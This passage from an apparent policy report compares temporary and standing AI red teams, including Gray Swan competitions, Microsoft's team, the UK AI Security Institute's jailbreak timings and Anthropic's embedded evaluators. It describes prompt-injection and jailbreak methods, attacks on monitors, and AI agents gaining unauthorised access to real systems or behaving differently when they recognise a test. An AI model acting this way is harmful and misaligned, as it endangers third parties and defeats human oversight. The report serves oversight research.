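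Gray Swan's events are also becoming less like one-offs. The company repeated its indirect-injection competition several times in 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In November the report described a three-week bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in agents as customers use them. Reflection, a co-sponsor, called it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but had no results to report yet.

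### What a crowd can add

The best argument for temporary teams is their variety. Kennedy and colleagues say that companies' own red teams may be too similar to one another and may rely on the developer's idea of harm. Such teams could miss attacks like those on Llama in Marathi and Telugu, because a tester has to know a language to find a model's weaknesses in it. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence and Singapore's government ran an exercise across nine countries and languages to look for bias that English-speaking testers might overlook. The exercise also produced data for new tests.

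Testers' professional backgrounds also matter. The CAMLIS tester who wrote about the missing report has a doctorate in the humanities. In an earlier post, *Red Teaming 2*, the tester says people can often get past safeguards with ordinary language, which takes "rhetorical expertise" more than technical skill. The missile-defence programme of the 1990s also relied on newcomers.

However, the late-2025 results suggest that a few very good attackers matter more than the size of the crowd. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, and that four of the five families of attacks that worked across several scenarios came from one person each. Open recruitment is still useful, because nobody knew beforehand who those people would be. A permanent unit could use competitions to find such people and then offer them jobs.

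Crowds are also cheap. Prize money in both Gray Swan competitions averaged about $86 per participant, far less than a salary, and the organisers get much of the labour almost free. The $86 excludes the costs of the website, the models and the judges.

Public events can also make testing more legitimate, because people who will live with these systems have a reasonable claim to help test them. The DEF CON organisers brought in 220 students from 18 states, and the White House science adviser spent an hour trying the challenges. But *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and three public events, asks whether such exercises protect the public or merely use it as a resource. The DEF CON visitors could attack the models, but the organisers had already written the challenges and set the points.

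### When the team goes home

The late-2025 competition ended before the attackers ran out of successful attacks. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the last thousand attempts worked about as often as earlier ones. This suggests that more time would have produced more successes. It is weaker evidence that more time would have revealed new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and participants could keep reusing a good attack.

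One-off teams also rarely check whether the flaws they find have been fixed. The CAMLIS testers were responsible for breaking the products and assessing the framework, but not for checking the repairs. The Gray Swan competitions did better because they kept successful attacks for use on later models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of them, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

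Google's newer model may well be safer, but the comparison is biased in its favour. Some of the stored attacks were in the collection because they had worked on the older model, while nobody in the competition had attacked the newer one. Replays are also unreliable, because many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had broken. A developer therefore needs to repeat an attack many times before deciding that a fix works, and then let skilled people try to get around the fix.

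Comparing separate events is even harder. Attackers succeeded in 3.4 percent of attempts in the first Gray Swan competition and 3.2 percent in the second, but the second used different models and scenarios, excluded direct attacks and usually required attackers to hide what they had done. Agents could have become much more or much less resistant to attack despite the similar rates. Even within the first competition, one OpenAI model joined after participants had practiced for weeks, which may have made it look weaker than it was. The FAR.AI leaderboard avoided some of these problems by testing four models under identical conditions.

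*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, argues that competitions are still valuable because people adapt their attacks to each defence, while fixed tests become outdated. Organisers lose that ability to adapt when the participants leave. Gray Swan gave the British and American institutes the full set of attacks from its second competition, so their staff can study what worked. But they would still have to find the handful of people behind the best attacks to learn what those people would try next.

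## Standing AI red teams at Microsoft and the UK AI Security Institute

Microsoft and the British government each keep an AI red team that stays together between tests. Microsoft's team attacks the company's own products, while the British team attacks models owned by private companies. Both have had years to build tools and gain experience, unlike the teams at DEF CON and CAMLIS.

### Inside Microsoft

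Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, building on its existing security red teams. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or about one operation every two and a half weeks. At first, the team looked for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning systems. After Microsoft began adding chatbots to its products in 2023, the team increasingly tested for harmful content and attacked assistants that can read a user's email or act on the user's behalf.

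Microsoft's red team only looks for problems, and the product teams have the staff and money to fix them. Other Microsoft teams run standard safety benchmarks, which make models easy to compare because every model gets the same questions. The red team spends its time on harms that no benchmark covers yet. In one operation, it connected a language model to speech software to build a prototype that could try to scam people in a spoken conversation.

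The team describes every attack by the system under attack, the person the testers are imitating, their methods, the weakness they exploit, and the resulting harm. In an indirect prompt injection on an email assistant, for example, the testers imitate a scammer. The weakness is that the assistant can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from the text it is summarising, and the harm could be data theft or harmful software installed through a malicious link.

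Unlike the opposing force at Fort Irwin, the testers play ordinary users as well as enemies, because a model can hurt users without anyone attacking it. The ordinary users they play include people who are grieving or thinking about harming themselves.

Before an operation, the team identifies the harm that could occur and works backwards to the ways of causing it, which helps it decide what to leave out. A small model that knows little about weapons may not need testing for weapons advice, and a model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model helping someone write a story.

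The team has found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused dangerous requests in text but often complied when the same instructions were placed in an image. Many of the best attacks also combine weaknesses in several parts of a product. Testing only the AI model would have missed a flaw in one video-processing application, where an outdated piece of ordinary software could have given an attacker access to Microsoft's internal resources.

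### What Microsoft's team carried forward

PyRIT, a free software toolkit the team developed, is the clearest thing it took from one product to the next. PyRIT stores test prompts, rewrites them in different forms, runs known attack strategies and scores the answers. It can also repeat an attack many times to show how often it works. The common way of describing attacks also makes it easier to compare weaknesses in different products.

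Some of the team's judgement is harder to automate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges could recognise hate speech but were less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity, so the team brought in specialists. To check an image generator for gender bias, testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team is also writing guidelines with psychologists and doctors for judging how chatbots treat users in distress. A team that disbanded after each product would have to collect this advice again or rely on someone else's notes.

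The best example of fixing the problems a red team finds is Phi-3, a family of small language models. Microsoft put the models through several rounds of attack and repair, which the team calls a break-fix cycle. The team later tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English, and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well. It cautioned that this might not hold for languages with less training data. The CAMLIS testers found failures in several such languages, though in a different company's model.

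This shows that the team has accumulated tools and knowledge. It is weaker evidence that permanence helps the team find more, because Bullwinkel and colleagues are describing their own work and don't compare it with that of a newly formed team. They also don't say how many of their findings the product teams fixed, though they report that the developers of the video application updated the old component and isolated it from the network.

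### Deadlines, bosses and the defending team

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study by Ren, Cheon and Li, gives a less reassuring picture of company red teams. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who red teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. None of them described Microsoft's team from the inside. More than half had less than a year's experience, and the researchers found some of them through other participants. The study can therefore show how a company might weaken its red team, but not how often this happens.

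Timing caused much of the trouble. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then a serious finding could delay the launch or force developers to redesign the product. One participant said his boss began hinting on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win.

Another participant's team attacked weather-prediction software, pausing the sensors that supplied the AI system and producing fake disaster warnings. Managers at first found the warnings entertaining and thought they might help promote the product on social media. But the flaw lay in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not repair it. When the managers understood the flaw, they ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the participant said. Exercise control at Millennium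 Challenge also restrained its adversary after a success, but it could justify this because thousands of troops were waiting to train.

Red teams were often junior and outnumbered. One had six junior members facing 17 senior engineers, and another consisted of four part-time interns. An intern would find it hard to insist on delaying a product that a senior engineer wants to release.

Some companies mainly wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. One tester worked from a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant firm in AI safety but would aim to be the second least. She thought Microsoft's strong market position allowed it to take security more seriously, though she was judging from outside the company.

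Working closely with the defenders also made some red teamers less inventive. One participant said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws related to that training, and so fall into the defenders' traps. This is one reason to replace some members of a permanent team regularly. Another is the strain on red teamers, who may spend months reading or watching disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers need to be able to step away and get mental health support. Most of the companies in the interview study offered no formal support.

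### The British institute

The AI Security Institute avoids some of these pressures because it has no product to launch. The British government announced it in November 2023 and has backed it with £360 million. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, the institute has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Xander Davies leads its red team.

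The institute pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some see the job as temporary public service. This helps with recruitment but also suggests that people may leave after a few years, which is how the Pentagon's cyber red teams lost much of their skill.

The UK AI Security Institute has no regulatory power. On its blog, it calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes testing safeguards. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company was withholding from the public.

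Developers have given the UK AI Security Institute a lot of help. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on what the models should refuse, so that the institute could test its protections against biological misuse. The institute could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. OpenAI turned off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. Commercial cloud companies were less open with the Pentagon's red teams.

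The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. The institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to the next model, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. Companies have a reason to cooperate too, because they learn about serious flaws in private and can try to fix them before criminals find them.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

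The institute's best-known result compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer requests related to biological weapons took an expert 10 minutes on the first model and seven hours on the second. The AI Security Institute did not name either model or say whether the same company made both. The table adds later figures from OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

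| Model | Type of request | Time to a universal jailbreak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Publicly known attack, 98% success |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours | New attack, 89% success |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours | Found in every round of testing |

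The times for the first two models differ about 42-fold, but the two tests involved different kinds of work. For the first model, the expert used an attack that somebody else had already published, so the 10 minutes exclude the time it took to invent. For the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), therefore oversimplifies when it calls the gap a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between generations of models.

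The need for a new attack is good evidence of progress, perhaps better than the ratio. A criminal who could only copy methods from the internet would have broken the first model but probably not the second. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

Progress was also uneven. On one model, the institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. For the same category of request, they needed about 30 minutes on one recent model and five hours on a recent model from another company. They needed 20 minutes on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

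The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a prize competition, and found that capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate programs that watch for harmful conversations. If he is right, a company that stops investing could release a more capable model that is easier to break.

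### What the hours measure

Davies calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". That time depends on the attackers' speed as well as the defences. A 42-fold rise in hours would mean that the defences had become 84 times harder to break if the institute's experts had become twice as fast between the two tests, or 21 times harder if they had become half as fast.

A permanent team reduces this problem compared with using two unrelated groups, but doesn't remove it. The institute's attackers learn from every test, and in February 2026 they announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI says that outside red teamers who return for several launches "build their knowledge and techniques of attacks over time". This growing skill is a good reason to invite them back, but it also means that a fall in hours isn't proof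 that the safeguards have become worse.

Luck also matters, because each figure comes from a single successful search. If search times vary as much as the wait for a random event, two equally well-defended models would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5 percent of the time. The institute had studied more than 30 systems by then and chose these two models to illustrate progress in certain safeguards, so the pair is probably not typical. Repeated tests by several experts would give a more reliable estimate.

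The 2026 figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The six hours for GPT-5.5 concerns cyberattacks, while the seven hours for the earlier model concerns biological misuse, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards got worse. The times also depend on how much help testers had. For GPT-5.6, they could see OpenAI's exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on what its filters had flagged. A real attacker would have none of this and would probably need longer.

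The help may partly explain why the institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours while FAR.AI found none below an estimated cost of $14,000. The two groups may also have used different requests or tested different versions of the safeguards.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Its best attack completed 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The institute's experts still found jailbreaks that left the model about as capable as before. They had inside access, so the comparison isn't even, but it suggests that skilled people can find weaknesses that a very large automated search misses.

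In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the tests measured how often the models refused attacks that OpenAI selected, not how long an expert would need to invent one that works.

The institute could separate changes in its team's skill from changes in model defences by occasionally attacking an old model again. If today's team breaks it in half the time, without using what it remembers about that model, the team has probably become about twice as fast. New recruits who have never seen the old model would be best suited to this test. Developers would have to keep old models and safeguards available, and the test would still measure only skills that work on old defences.

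### Who decides what to test, release and publish

Microsoft's red team chooses which weaknesses to look for in an operation and works with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define harmful content. The institute chooses its own research priorities, and by July 2026 it had also begun attacking AI companies' internal monitors. But when it tests safeguards, it tries to obtain answers that break the developer's own policy. A developer with a lenient policy could look safer than it is, because the testers would have fewer forbidden answers to obtain. OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests for the GPT-5.5 test.

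Neither team has a documented power to delay a release. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a team that reports risks to the people building the product, and mention no right to stop a launch. The institute can only try to persuade developers. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them, but an error in the version OpenAI provided prevented the institute from checking the final setup. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported and then released the model, although the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

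In June 2026 the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by removing access for everyone. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company said officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on 1 July, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide. Forkast points out that GPT-5.6 went on general release even though the institute's findings suggested its jailbreaks might be more serious. A power to stop releases can be as inconsistent as a voluntary system if nobody has agreed on how severe a flaw must be to justify using it.

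Microsoft's team has published its methods, its toolkit and a few cases, mostly without naming the products. The institute also keeps much of its work private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. It did not name the models in its jailbreak comparison, and the hours for GPT-5.5 became public through OpenAI and press interviews.

The institute has been more open about how models behave. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it has also disclosed a serious incident in its own testing. It has good reason to withhold detailed jailbreaks, which would help attackers. Publishing the time an expert needed, the type of request and whether anyone had confirmed the fix would reveal much less, and OpenAI has already published all three for GPT-5.5.

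## Outside evaluators with lasting access to AI companies

Microsoft's red team belongs to the company whose products it attacks, and the British institute tests whatever models companies agree to give it access to. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, promised to let outsiders work inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators should see far more than a visiting red team. But their main job is to check what the company does and whether its safety claims are true, and they could do that for years without attacking anything.

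### The September commitment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the plan in an essay on 12 September. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic that week and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. AI agents from both companies had recently broken into other organisations' systems.

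The evaluators are supposed to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind a model and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it.

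On 18 September, Anthropic named the first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's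 agents broke into in July.

METR's right to publish is limited. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes notes that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish its view of the risk but may not be able to explain the reasons for it.

Other companies have promised less. In September, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could probably keep that pledge by hiring an auditor for a few weeks, without giving anyone a desk or a staff login.

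Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already cooperated in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, the companies could redact non-public information and withdraw partway through.

### Evaluating a company and attacking its systems

An embedded evaluator at the museum from the start of this report would be an inspector with a staff badge. She could read the guards' schedule, sit in on meetings and ask why nobody had fixed the lock on the loading dock. She would learn things the three hired thieves never could, but somebody would still have to try to break in through the dock at night to find out whether the guards would stop a thief.

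METR does both kinds of work, usually as separate projects. According to its publications list, one staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found a number of new vulnerabilities.

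One or two people found new weaknesses quickly, which suggests that more remained. At the Pentagon, attackers who stayed in the networks for months found serious vulnerabilities that years of short exercises had missed. An embedded team could test AI companies with the same kind of sustained attack, but only if attacking is part of its job. Accenture's assignment explicitly includes red teaming, while METR's published work from inside Anthropic has so far been closer to an audit.

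The two jobs can support each other. An attacker can test a company's claim that its monitors would catch a misbehaving model. Getting past the monitors in an afternoon is better evidence than the opinion of an evaluator who has read all the design documents and agrees with the company. The evaluator can then find out whether the company fixed the weakness or only discussed it.

### METR's October review

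In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covers February to July. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with aims of its own might cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging the company's research.

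Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives three reasons for the rating. It argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It also considers it very unlikely that Anthropic has failed to detect severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. Finally, it argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

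On 20 October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

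This agreement is much less reassuring than it may seem, because an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model. Anthropic also lists the possibility that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. If the argument relied more on safeguards, the company could hope to strengthen them as its models improved.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods would often miss a high risk, a reassuring result is weak evidence, as it is when airport screeners pass an easy test. Suppose, for illustration, that the methods would produce a reassuring result 95 percent of the time when the risk was low and 70 percent of the time when it was high. A reassuring result would then raise the odds that the risk was low by only about a third.

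Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring and no way to know it.

However, this was not yet an embedded evaluation. METR had agreed to do the review before the October announcement, and the reviewers relied solely on the internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback led only to small changes that did not affect their conclusions. The review is good evidence that an outsider can learn something important from a company's private documents, and that Anthropic let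 METR publish criticism when it had the power to stop it.

### What documents leave out

A reviewer who sees only a company's report depends on what the company noticed and chose to write down. The August report disclosed that a gap in one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for 11 months.

In another case, an outsider's request helped before the outsider had read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

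Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. Six evaluators could not repeat that review by hand, because at one minute per transcript it would take them about 13 years. They will have to rely on samples and AI tools, and they will need to know how far they can trust those tools when the model being investigated is also the one reviewing the transcripts.

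Conversations with staff can help outside evaluators decide where to look. An engineer may know which monitor everyone ignores, or which safety check the company shortened to meet a deadline, even if no document mentions it. METR (2025) used interviews with key employees, along with internal documents and written answers, for an earlier review, but the company knew about those interviews in advance. An evaluator who eats lunch in the same building can have unscheduled conversations. Employees may still hold back if they worry about their jobs or about harming a company they believe in.

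Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. She has an interest in the question because Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but her point is sound. If two teams with the same access reach different conclusions, the public needs some way to find out why.

### More access and more redactions

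METR's next, deeper assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data for the study, and METR published the results on 5 November.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The October review, based on one document, had needed no redactions.

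Redactions are probably normal when evaluators have deep access, because the more an evaluator sees, the more of the evidence is secret. Anthropic's reason is also reasonable, since helping competitors build powerful AI faster would defeat part of the purpose of evaluating it. But the same details are commercially valuable, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's lead.

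As a partial remedy, METR negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Redaction does the most harm in such cases, because another expert who saw the same evidence might reach a different conclusion.

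One example that did become public shows how much wording can matter. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two. There, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

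METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The public statement was accurate, but it made the models seem further from that threshold than they were.

### Could the evaluators become too friendly?

The Defense Science Board's worry about "captured" red teams applies equally to evaluators who share an office with the company they are judging, because they may gradually adopt the company's view of what counts as a serious problem.

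SE Gyges (2026) published the harshest criticism, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a few days after Amodei's essay, and answered the title question "No." METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

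Money is another concern. METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. The most recent link is indirect, through a $10 million grant from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded, and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on any such grant.

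The Accenture arrangement looks less independent on paper. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture would lose something by damaging confidence in a product it uses so widely. Wackenhut had a similar conflict when it carried out mock attacks on nuclear plants that its own guards defended. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

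The best reply to the charge of capture is METR's record so far.

| Review published | What METR could use | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Internal documents, written answers and staff interviews | Agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low |
| May 2026 | The February Risk Report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research |
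| October 2026 | The internal August Risk Report | Agreed that misalignment risk was low, but found the case for ruling out misalignment far from adequate |
| November 2026 | The private August report and extensive other data | Catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of the May review and listed the differences, which makes it harder to soften a finding quietly. METR's criticism has not become gentler as its access has grown. But the six employees moved in only in October, and capture usually takes longer than two months. The record also can't show findings that METR was too polite to pursue.

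Staffing is also a problem. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. More money will help METR hire, but the people best qualified to judge a frontier company often have friends at one or used to work at one. An organisation that banned all such ties might end up with independent evaluators who don't understand what they are evaluating.

Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't dismiss them. METR's evaluators can embarrass Anthropic, but they can't fine it, delay a model or make it fix anything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an external review of the August report. It had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

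Amodei has partly accepted this objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and mandatory risk assessments. Until such a law exists, the main protection for METR's access is the bad publicity Anthropic would face for withdrawing it.

Deep access also creates security risks, because every organisation that has it gives intruders another way in and adds another place where someone can make a mistake. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. All four of Claude's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet.

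### What governments can require

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary testing. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the centre access to major new models before and after release, but no authority to block them. The centre shares its findings with the developer. It published some of them at first but has since stopped, so the public knows little about what its testers find.

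The September accord doesn't give auditors an obvious way to stop a release either. Anthropic's summary describes a pledge to work with auditors, which leaves each company to choose its own and negotiate what they may publish. The pledge may still be useful, because a company that has signed in public will find it harder to refuse all outside scrutiny, and its employees can ask their managers when the evaluators are coming.

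The US government can act more forcefully, as it did in June when it restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. But that order was not based on a published test with a known pass mark, so developers could not tell from it which findings would block their next model.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to document the results. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

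| Arrangement | Is outside testing compulsory? | Can the tester stop a release? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | No | Anthropic and the evaluators; the public sees the conclusions and some evidence |
| US testing centre's 2024 agreements | No | No | The developer and the government; the public at first saw some results |
| EU AI Act | When the Commission orders it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The developer and the Commission, with protection for trade secrets |

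The Commission has the strongest powers in the table, but developers do not need a licence from it before each release. It can order its own evaluation when a company's documents don't show whether the company is following the law, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. By then the model may already have millions of users. An embedded evaluator could have seen the same problem during training, but would have needed the company's cooperation to get it fixed.

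## How testing AI models differs from testing people and networks

AI models are unusual targets for red teams. They may behave differently when they recognise a test, and developers replace them every few months. Other software can do much of the attacking. During a test, a model may also attack people who never agreed to take part. Each of these differences could make a permanent adversary unit more or less useful.

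### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of tests and real conversations and asking which were which. Given one of each, the models would have picked out the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study.

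The models were answering a direct question, so this doesn't show how often they consider the matter unprompted or act on it. Some apparent awareness may also be only sensitivity to format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that a common way of measuring awareness from a model's internal activity mostly detects the standard layout of benchmark questions. If so, red teamers who write their own realistic requests have less reason to worry about it than people who run benchmarks.

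There is better evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the evaluation company Apollo Research, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' reasoning about tests, and less when they added it. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found effects on safety, but these varied between models. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score.

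A model's awareness that it is being tested usually weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. A jailbreak that works on a model that suspects a test is still a real weakness. But if every attack fails, the model may have been on guard because it suspected a test, like the nuclear plant guards who knew which night to expect an attack. The exception, which Li and colleagues mention, is a model that misbehaves because it has concluded that the situation is simulated and nothing it does will matter.

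### Models that recognise the tester

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a study of a related problem, user awareness. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 users, in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
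- celebrities from other fields
- invented members of the public

Each user gave Claude the same items, about 100 for each of four tasks, and the right response never depended on who was asking. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chances of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

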